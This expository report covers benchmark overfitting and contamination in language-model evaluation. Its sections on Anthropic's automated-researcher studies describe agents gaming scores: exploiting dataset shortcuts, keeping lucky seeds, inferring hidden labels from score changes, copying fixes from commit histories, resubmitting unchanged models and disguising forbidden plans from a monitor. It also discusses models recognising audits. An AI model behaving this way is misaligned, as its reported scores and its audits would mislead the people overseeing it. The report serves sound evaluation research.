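Mania and colleagues found the same similarity inside automated searches. In one search over neural network designs for CIFAR-10, 20 randomly chosen candidates had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. An outer loop that proposes small changes to one program is likely to produce candidates that resemble each other even more than models from separate laboratories do. The protection this gives a reused test set lasts only as long as the candidates stay similar. Mania and colleagues studied only image classifiers and don't know why the models are so alike.

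### When developers can train toward the test

The image classifiers in these studies used a fixed training set, and researchers learned about the test images mainly through scores. Language model developers choose their own training data, often from text that includes public benchmarks and discussions of them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) distinguishes several ways test data can reach a model. Related examples may appear in both the training and test sets, test examples may be near-copies of training examples, or developers may query the same held-out set repeatedly. Removing exact copies from the training data isn't enough, because paraphrased questions and datasets derived from a benchmark can remain.

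Developers can also train a model for a test without using any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt described this problem in a 2024 paper, *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence*. Suppose a new language model scores 70% on school mathematics and an older one scores 60%. If the new model's developer trained it on a million similar problems, the ten-point gap may reflect that practice rather than a better model. "Emergence" refers to abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Practice can also distort comparisons between smaller and larger models if developers prepare the larger ones more thoroughly.

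The French tutor has the same problem if she compares her class with one that spent the term on past papers. New questions by the same examiners won't show which class knows more French, because the practice helps with those too. She could give both classes the same past papers for a month and test them again. Similarly, researchers can train every language model on the same practice material before comparing them. This removes unequal preparation from the comparison, but it measures how well the models do after practice, and people may use them without it.

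### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. New votes keep arriving, so a developer can't memorise an answer key. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that a few companies have gained an advantage in other ways.

The first is undisclosed testing. Some providers could test several variants privately before release and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. If 27 variants were equally good, the best measured rating would on average be about two standard errors too high. This inflation would fade if the operators rated the released model only on new votes, but would persist to the extent that they kept the old ones.

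The second is access to data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Even limited additional Arena data produced relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same kind of questions. A gain of that size would turn a score of 20% into about 42%. The researchers describe the result as overfitting to the Arena rather than an improvement in general quality. Since the gain appeared on a separate test set, it isn't sample overfitting in this report's sense. The models got better at pleasing the Arena's visitors, whose preferences don't match everything else people want from a model.

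Private testing is acceptable in itself. A company that tries 27 variants on real users may well release a model that users like better, and comparing the variants resembles any other use of a selection split. Private testing becomes unfair when only some companies can do it, and misleading when nobody publishes the number of attempts, because readers who don't know that a rating was the best of 27 can't discount it accordingly.

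### OpenAI's withdrawals from two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from public Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and must fix the fault. Tests that the model can't see determine whether it succeeded. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed faulty ones.

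OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the set. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one problem, a correct solution would fail unless the model happened to name a new function `get_annotation`. Other tests checked for fixes to additional faults that the description left out.

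These flaws lower the scores of models that solve the stated problem, while contamination inflates scores when a model has already seen the answer. OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns to find out what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that was in the project's release notes but not in the task description.

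The two defects reinforce each other, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that nobody could pass from the description alone. About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. If a model without prior knowledge failed all of them, it could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Further gains could therefore come largely from memory. OpenAI's evidence shows that exposure happened but doesn't measure how many points it added. The company also had an interest in the outcome, since the benchmark ranks its models against competitors'. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

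OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, although it had found some contamination there too. The contamination was less frequent, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and the company retracted the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent programmer's audit of the full set, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

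Models had also found the answers while taking the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), the coding-tool company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

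The rate of copying isn't the same as the inflation in the score. The model retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points when the web was blocked. If its other results stayed the same, it could solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Copying accounts for the remaining quarter, although blocking the web may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation.

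Models can also look answers up during training. If a developer uses such tasks to score an outer loop and leaves the histories accessible, the search will favour versions of the model that look answers up. The gap between validation and test scores would not reveal this, just as it did not when AIRA2's agent looked up FinQA answers.

### Private sets, fresh questions and submission limits

Keeping the questions private is the most obvious defence against contamination, and SWE-bench Pro does this for some of its tasks. Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro*, a vendor's guide, describes 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks whose results are never published, and 276 private tasks with a separate leaderboard. OpenAI reported scores on the public tasks. The hidden tasks could be used to check those scores, but only if someone publishes comparable results for both the public and hidden tasks.

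A private set must also be large enough. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports results for every entry on a text-search leaderboard, using its 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. The public leader did not come first on the private set, and with fuller relevance labels it came fifth or sixth. That could reflect overfitting, but with only 45 queries it could also be due to chance, and the new labels change what the score rewards.

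Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, asked whether privacy keeps benchmarks useful for longer. They studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer distinguishes the best models. For each of 60 language benchmarks, they took the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, and calculated

$$S = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^{2}\right),$$

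where SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is close to 1 when the top five are within noise of one another. Twenty-nine of the benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues classify as high saturation. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding the test data isn't enough to prevent saturation.

That conclusion rests on only four private benchmarks. If two of the four were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The index also depends on a generous allowance for noise, because it treats a test of $n$ examples as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. For top scores of 90% and 86% on 10,000 examples, the index is 0.47, or moderate saturation. With the ordinary standard error, it would be almost zero. Akhtar and colleagues show that other settings change the order of the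 benchmarks little but move most of the benchmarks to a different category.

Saturation differs from overfitting. A benchmark saturates when several models have truly mastered its task, and there is no reason to expect secrecy to prevent that. The study therefore can't show whether private tests protect against contamination. It does suggest that expert-written benchmarks take longer to saturate. The ARC-AGI puzzles were among its unsaturated examples, but leading models now score above 90% on the first version.

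Akhtar and colleagues also recommend regular refreshes and rotating hidden subsets. Questions written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data, so dated questions give strong protection against memorised answers, but none against practising the task. Refreshing also makes scores hard to compare over time. Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce ImageNet exactly and still changed the scores by more than ten points, so if a model's score drops from 78% to 67% on a new edition, the new questions may simply be harder. Running old and new models on the same edition, as Recht and colleagues did, solves this problem.

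Evidence for limiting submissions is weaker still. Roelofs and colleagues found so little overfitting in competitions with tens of thousands of entries that they doubt such limits make machine learning more reliable. Their doubt applies when test sets are large and random and contestants are trying to solve the task. The number of submissions would matter a great deal if the test set had 90 examples or if someone were running the voting attack.

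### When rankings hold up better than scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote both the Kaggle and the model-similarity studies, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In the Kaggle study, he and his co-authors concluded that any overfitting did not change which submissions belonged near the top, which is one reason the mistake did so little harm. The ImageNet replication is stronger evidence for trusting rankings over scores, since the scores fell by more than ten points but the order barely changed.

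A ranking can hold only between models whose scores differ by more than the noise. Roelofs and colleagues point out that large changes in rank on Kaggle often mean nothing, because hundreds of contestants may have almost the same score. On a 500-task benchmark, a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so two models a point apart could easily swap places on fresh tasks.

Reliable rankings also depend on the models having had similar preparation. The ImageNet models had mostly been trained on the same images, so a harder test affected them all in much the same way. If one language model has seen the fixes in SWE-bench Verified and another hasn't, or if one company has Arena data and another doesn't, their scores are inflated by different amounts and the ranking can be wrong. The 2019 replications are therefore weaker evidence about today's language model rankings than about rankings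 of the image classifiers they tested.

### Queries that outsiders cannot count

Kaggle's server records every submission, so Roelofs and colleagues could relate overfitting to the amount of reuse. Most benchmarks have no such record. Anyone with the ImageNet validation labels could test a model privately, and Mania and colleagues note that practitioners often evaluate many more models than they publish. A language model developer can run a public benchmark on every intermediate version of a model, use the results to compare data mixtures, and report a single score.

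Outsiders can still detect the effect of this reuse by building a new test set, but they can't tell how many queries produced it. If a model scores equally well on old and new questions, its developer may have run ten thousand internal comparisons on the old set, or only ten. Only the first case would reassure someone planning a search with ten thousand steps. A lower score on the new set is just as hard to interpret, since it might come from heavy tuning, contaminated training data or harder questions.

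The published models are also a selected group. A laboratory that noticed severe overfitting in a model would probably discard it, so no replication would include it. To measure how quickly a held-out score becomes less reliable as a measure of generalisation in such a laboratory, researchers would need its internal logs, including every candidate's score, the changes that followed each score, and results on a sealed test set that nobody had consulted during development.

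## A laboratory report on agents climbing a held-out score

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how nine AI agents spent five days raising a single held-out score. The researchers then tried some of the agents' ideas on new tasks and on a commercial model. The report also lists the ways agents gamed the scoring.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

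The task comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Developers train current language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. This will become unreliable if models produce work that people can't judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied the problem by letting a small language model stand in for the human supervisor and a larger one for the more capable AI. The procedure has three steps:

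1. Train the small model on correct labels. This weak teacher then labels new examples and makes many mistakes.
2. Train the large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

The student might simply learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. But a large model may already be able to recognise a good answer, in which case the teacher only has to draw out an ability that is already there. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far this succeeds:

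$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score. Dividing by the gap magnifies noise. In this example, a change of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05.

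On language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap when a much weaker model supervised GPT-4. They recovered nearly 80% when they also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions. Results were particularly poor for predicting which chat answers people prefer, the task that Anthropic's agents worked on.

### Nine agents and a remote scorer

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace. They had to find a good way to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, using labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion. A training run took less than two hours, so they could try many ideas. They shared findings on a forum and uploaded their code for one another to use.

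Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels for the training and test data from the workspaces. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions for the test examples to a remote scorer, which returned the PGR. Agents could submit as often as they liked. Some of the test examples came from the same two datasets as the training examples, and the rest came from two others, so the score also rewarded methods that worked on data from a different source.

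After 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, the best PGR was 0.97. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. If the teacher's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling 80%, those scores would mean student accuracies of 79.4% and 64.6%.

Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as reweighting the training data. When the researchers left out the directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, but they still reached almost three times the human baseline. In his newsletter *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) lists the assigned directions among the caveats, because people supplied some of the diversity that made the search work.

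### New tasks and a production model

The 0.97 is a score on the data the agents were trying to do well on. Each later test was further from that data.

| Test | What differs from the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | Nothing | PGR of 0.97 for the best idea and 0.23 for the best human-tuned baseline |
| Mathematics | Task and data | PGR of 0.94 for the best idea and 0.75 for a second one |
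| Code | Task and data | PGR of 0.47 for the best idea; the second made matters worse |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on chat helpfulness | Data, model and training system | Gain of 0.5 points, within noise, for an idea with a PGR of 0.78 in the search |

The mathematics and code tasks both involve judging whether a proposed solution is correct. Wen and colleagues could retune each idea's hyperparameters for the new task but not add or remove components. The best idea kept nearly all of its PGR on mathematics. It lost half on code, but its PGR of 0.47 was still about double the human-tuned baseline there. The second idea relied heavily on the strong model's judgements before any training. Wen and colleagues attribute its failure to those judgements being much weaker on code than on mathematics.

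Published accounts disagree about which idea the researchers tried on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes it as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the winning method failed in production. But the full study by Wen and colleagues identifies it as a different idea, with a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have done on a production model. The gain of 0.5 is in points on a held-out evaluation rather than in PGR, so it isn't directly comparable with the other results.

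The idea they tried combines two imperfect opinions about each pair of answers, the teacher's label and the strong model's own preference before training. It estimates how often the teacher is right on examples of that kind, and then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, the teacher picks B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples. The probability that A is better is then

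$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61,$$

so the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model had been undecided, the probability would be 0.40, and the teacher's label would stand.

On the production data, the model's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels usefully. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw those preferences out, since they had only asked the model to choose between A and B in a single token, without reasoning first. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they worked with.

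Both explanations may be right, and one trial isn't enough to tell them apart. The second idea's failure on code is some evidence for the broader explanation, since that method also relied on the strong model's initial judgements and failed where they were poor. Repeating the production trial with a better way of eliciting preferences would test the narrower explanation.

Burns and colleagues had partly guarded against this kind of surprise. They too scored their methods against correct labels many times, but throughout the project they held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of their language tasks. Anthropic's agents searched with one pair of small models, so their score did not measure whether a method would work on larger models.

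### How agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues observed several kinds of exploit that they had not predicted. Some used shortcuts in the datasets. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. For the code task, the researchers had collected solutions from several language models to keep any one model's style from becoming a clue. An agent grouped the solutions by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.

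Other agents picked lucky random seeds, which is sample overfitting. The seed determines the random choices made when training a neural network. These agents ran the same method with many seeds and kept the model that scored highest. In the most extreme case, an agent used the winning model to train the next generation, picked the luckiest of those, and repeated the process, so each round built on the luck of the previous one.

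Agents also inferred correct labels from changes in the score without being asked, much as the attackers in the statistical theory do. They focused on the five test examples they were least sure about. On a test set of 2,000 examples, with a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, correcting all five would add only about 0.01 to the PGR. But an agent with unlimited submissions could use the same technique on many more examples.

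On the code task, agents wrote tests, ran the proposed solutions and saw which ones worked. This is a good way to judge code and would work on new problems too, but it counts as an exploit here because the researchers wanted to know how well a strong model can learn from a weak one, and running the code bypasses both models.

When the researchers patched the environment, agents found new exploits. The researchers therefore used chat preferences for the main search, because that dataset was the hardest to game, and kept mathematics and code for testing ideas afterwards. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that relied on exploits.

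They may not have caught everything. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, which tests how well language models find reward hacking in complete records of research agents' work. Every model tested missed many cases. The paper also describes how the maintainers of PostTrainBench, a benchmark for research agents, had to re-audit their leaderboard. Some agents had built training data around held-out items, and others had submitted instruction-tuned models in place of the base model they were supposed to train.

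### How much of the 0.97 could be luck

Wen and colleagues concede that with unlimited queries, their test set was "essentially" a validation set that included some out-of-distribution data. The same score guided the search, determined which method ranked best and served as the headline result. AIRA2, by contrast, used a separate data split to choose its final program.

To estimate roughly how much selection on the test set could inflate the score, suppose the set has 2,000 examples, the teacher is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 80%. The standard error of a score near the ceiling is about 0.9 points, so picking the best of 100 equally good models would add about 2.2 points of accuracy, or 0.11 of PGR. Repeated seed-picking could add more. But a rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 would correspond to about 15 points, far more than ordinary selection could produce. Luck on the chat examples is also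 unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because the PGR on mathematics was 0.94. Choosing hyperparameters by their test scores on mathematics would inflate that result too, though probably not by enough to make a poor method look this good.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether the agents were raising the score by adding more and more tricks. They measured the length of the code and a pseudocode summary, and had Claude rate the code's complexity. Complexity rose along with PGR at first, then stayed nearly constant while PGR kept rising. By the description-length argument, methods that stay simple have less room to overfit. But a lucky seed can raise the score without any added code, so some of the late gains could still be due to luck.

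Retraining the final method with new seeds and scoring it on fresh chat examples would be a more direct check. Some of the agents' methods are less exposed to this problem. One, with a PGR of 0.93, combines the predictions of models trained with 16 different seeds, so any single lucky seed raises the score less.

### Submission caps in practice

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the exploits only when the cap was very tight, at around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. With any cap loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and the same exploits appeared.

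This makes sense because the exploits need different numbers of submissions. Running code or using a dataset shortcut can succeed on the first submission. Picking lucky seeds inflates the score more with more submissions, but the inflation grows so slowly that cutting submissions from 1,000 to ten would remove only about half of it. Inferring labels from score changes is the only exploit on this list that needs many submissions to achieve much.

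Tight caps on submissions worked better in a search for text watermarks, hidden statistical signals that let a detector recognise AI-generated text. In *AutoMark*, Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) gave the first agent in each search four submissions to a private evaluation and each later agent one. They report that this led to more creative proposals and less hyperparameter tuning than other arrangements.

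Such a tight cap was workable partly because the watermarking agents had a public configuration for testing their designs, so they could learn a lot before submitting anything. Anthropic's agents had no correct labels, and the remote scorer was their only source of PGR measurements, so a limit of one or two submissions would have left them with almost no feedback.

A cap on each agent doesn't limit the whole search either. Every new watermarking agent could see all the earlier results, and together the agents submitted 52 schemes for evaluation. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore tested two selected schemes on a separate held-out set. One, ConcordMark, outperformed every existing scheme in the comparison.

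The operators could also have limited what each submission reveals, as the Ladder does by hiding small gains. With 2,000 examples and a 20-point gap, a single corrected label changes the PGR by 0.0025, so a fixed step of 0.02 would have kept agents from inferring labels one at a time. Because the nine agents shared their findings, the operators would have had to treat them as one participant. The dataset shortcuts would still have worked, since they produce large and repeatable gains.

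### Shortcuts that hold on out-of-distribution data

Wen and colleagues included out-of-distribution test data in all three tasks, partly to discourage methods that only worked on one dataset. The extra mathematics problems came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition. The extra code problems were harder ones from the same collection. Ideas that exploited patterns in the datasets scored well on these too.

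An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that test. For the mathematics task, the test would need problems on which the most common answer is usually wrong. Someone has to think of the shortcut before they can build such a test, and Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the shortcuts their agents found.

They recommend letting agents search on several domains and datasets at once, then testing the resulting ideas on entirely new datasets. Changing the task protects against shortcuts better than changing the source of the questions, because many shortcuts can't be used on the new task. For example, a method that picks the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem can't be applied to a pair of chat answers.

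Their check has a weakness, however, because mathematics and code were the two tasks with known shortcuts. The ban on adding components makes it unlikely that anyone deliberately built a shortcut into the transferred methods, but a general training method could still benefit from one by accident. For instance, a method that favours labels that fit patterns in the strong model's internal representations might pick up on which language model wrote a solution.

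Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from proposing ideas to designing metrics that agents can climb without overfitting. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, draws a related distinction between how often a system proposes novel work and how closely its score matches the quality people care about. More agents or more varied starting points can help a system propose novel work more often, but they don't correct a misleading score.

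### The comparison with human researchers

The human baseline comes from only two people, both authors of the study. They spent seven days tuning four existing methods, or about 112 hours between them if each worked eight hours a day. The agents worked for 800 hours, started with working implementations of the baseline methods, and were free to invent new ones. So the agents beat one modest human effort, which does not show that they are better than human researchers in general.

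A PGR of 0.23 is nevertheless plausible for existing methods. EleutherAI, a research group that also tried to improve weak-to-strong training, found that only one of its modifications showed possible signs of helping consistently. Burns and colleagues also got poor results on chat preferences.

The tests on mathematics and code partly answer the objection. The agents' best idea beat tuned versions of earlier methods on tasks that played no part in the main search, so its advantage wasn't just an artefact of climbing one score. The tests don't show what skilled researchers could have done with the same time, computing power and freedom to invent methods. A follow-up study recruited 28 human researchers, but they couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, and Anthropic doesn't treat that study as a direct comparison either.

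A fairer test would give people and agents the same computing budget and number of submissions, then score both groups' final methods on a sealed test set. Anthropic has released the code and datasets, so an outside group could run this test.

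## When the held-out score measures safety

Most of the scores described so far compare a model's output with a known answer, but honesty and other safe behaviour can rarely be scored this way. *Misalignment classifiers*, an essay on tools that flag bad behaviour by AI agents, points out that a wrong answer could be a deception or a mistake. For example, an agent that fails a test of dangerous skills might lack those skills or might be failing on purpose.

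A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it would help with a harmful request in ordinary use, it can easily refuse the same request in a test. This hardly matters for mathematics, because recognising a test doesn't enable a model to solve an equation it otherwise couldn't.

### Ten safety scores to climb

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how AI agents at Anthropic searched for training methods that would improve scores on safety benchmarks. The study covered ten alignment failures, which are ways a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator then tested the model and returned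 only summary scores. The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve on but never saw the test examples, and the rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model.

For each benchmark $b$, the safety headroom closed is

$$\mathrm{closed}(b) = \frac{\mathrm{score}_b - \mathrm{baseline}_b}{1 - \mathrm{baseline}_b},$$

where the baseline is the original model's score and 1 is a perfect score. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the headroom. The agents maximised the geometric mean of this quantity over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A single benchmark at or below its baseline reduces the whole score to zero, so an agent can't make up for a neglected benchmark by excelling on the others.

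| Failure | Behaviour | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | 67% |
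| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling what it doesn't know | 39% |
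| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of the truth | 26% |

Each figure is the best of 44 to 221 attempts, so it includes some luck. The benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average. If 150 models all had a true accuracy of 75% on four such benchmarks, with baselines of 50%, luck could add about eight points to the headroom closed by the best-scoring model. That is far too little to explain the result for deception.

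A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

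A safety score can also rise through a loophole in its definition. The deception agents optimised for scores on three parts of MASK, a benchmark that records a lie when a model under pressure contradicts the belief it expresses in other contexts. A human researcher who contributed ideas to the study warned that a model that stopped expressing beliefs would look safer while being less honest.

### What each check could detect

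Safety training can make a model less useful, so the evaluator also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, with 200 to 300 questions each. It rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the original model's interval. With so few questions, a method failed only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but all ten passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. Any one of the drops could be noise, but noise probably doesn't explain a drop in all ten methods. A search that only has to keep scores above a limit can select methods that reduce capability by as much as the limit allows.

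For each failure, the researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. It had to involve the same mechanism as the search benchmarks but use different scenarios, subject matter or format, so it could detect methods that depended on the search benchmarks' style. It was not meant to test whether a model that had stopped lying under pressure would still lie when instructed to, since that is a different mechanism. The top method on each leaderboard beat the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks.

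A single hidden benchmark can still be misleading. In a separate experiment, agents optimised for one prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of its headroom. The winning method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the headroom on two other benchmarks, but 69.4% on InjecAgent, the main study's hidden benchmark for prompt injection. A developer who checked only InjecAgent would have concluded that the method worked generally.

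The final test was an audit with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. An AI auditor holds conversations with the model, simulating users and tools, and an AI judge scores the result. In this study, the auditor invented new scenarios for each failure, and the judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. Among the leading methods, Chen and colleagues audited the one that scored highest on the hidden benchmark. The benchmark therefore served as the selection split, and Petri scores played no part in the selection.

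The reported methods beat the original models for almost every failure and conversation length. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods ranked lower on the leaderboard, using three-turn conversations.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method at the 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
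| Reported method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The two reported methods closed 82% and 79% of the headroom on their benchmarks. Under audit, the deception method closed only 28% of the distance to the safest score, while the prompt-injection method closed 86%. The scales aren't equivalent, but the deception method evidently looked much better on the benchmarks than it did under audit.

Methods at the top of the leaderboard also did little better under audit than those in the middle. The benchmarks may have contained no more useful information, or the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn in 30 minutes. Audit results may also have kept improving with benchmark scores, but too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. Chen and colleagues did not run experiments to distinguish these explanations.

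Petri can detect a method that works on single benchmark questions but fails in an unfamiliar conversation, though it can't reliably detect a model that recognises the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so behaviour it consistently misjudges would also go unnoticed.

The last check applied each method to a larger model. The deception method, developed on Gemma-2-2B, also reduced deception in Gemma-2-9B, which has 4.5 times as many parameters. For the other failures, the larger model was between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the original. This check could expose methods that rely on quirks of one small model, but not problems that appear only in much more capable systems.

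### Ideas from 28 human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of search.

Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the headroom for deception, averaged over several runs, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. These averages compare the best of many attempts in each run with a typical human proposal. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%.

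On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. This is a demanding standard for an untested proposal, because an idea scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark. Since the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, Chen and colleagues use the result mainly to argue for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. They add that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources.

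### When the audit becomes the objective

In further experiments, the agents optimised Petri scores directly. Twelve agents spent a week training an open model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve trained one with 72 billion. Each submission went through 548 conversations, which the judge scored on ten kinds of harm.

A model can score well on such an audit by refusing almost everything, so the researchers rejected any submission that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. For the smaller model, the best accepted submission scored 21.6 on a scale where 100 would be the maximum possible improvement, and the best rejected one scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved too many refusals. Without that rule, the search would have chosen a model that looked much safer but was less helpful.

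Another rule rejected models that showed more signs of recognising the audit. It covered only the text a model produced, so a model that recognised the audit without mentioning it would have passed.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a production model. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution, which used only about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the 65% is the best of more than 50 scores on the same audit the agent was optimising against, and it covers only ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

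### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

Matt MacDermott's post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* argues that a safety test keeps much more of its value if developers use it only to reject finished models rather than to train them. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that has the intended aims. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones will pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

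Now suppose the developer adds a term to the training loss that penalises failing the test, and that a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass. Training will probably find that change without altering the model's aims. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned is back to 10%. MacDermott acknowledges that this is a judgement about how training behaves, not a mathematical result.

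He compares the two approaches to two ways of finding a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first who can is probably a French speaker. Bob puts the sentence on a poster along with the offer, so people who speak no French can look up the translation.

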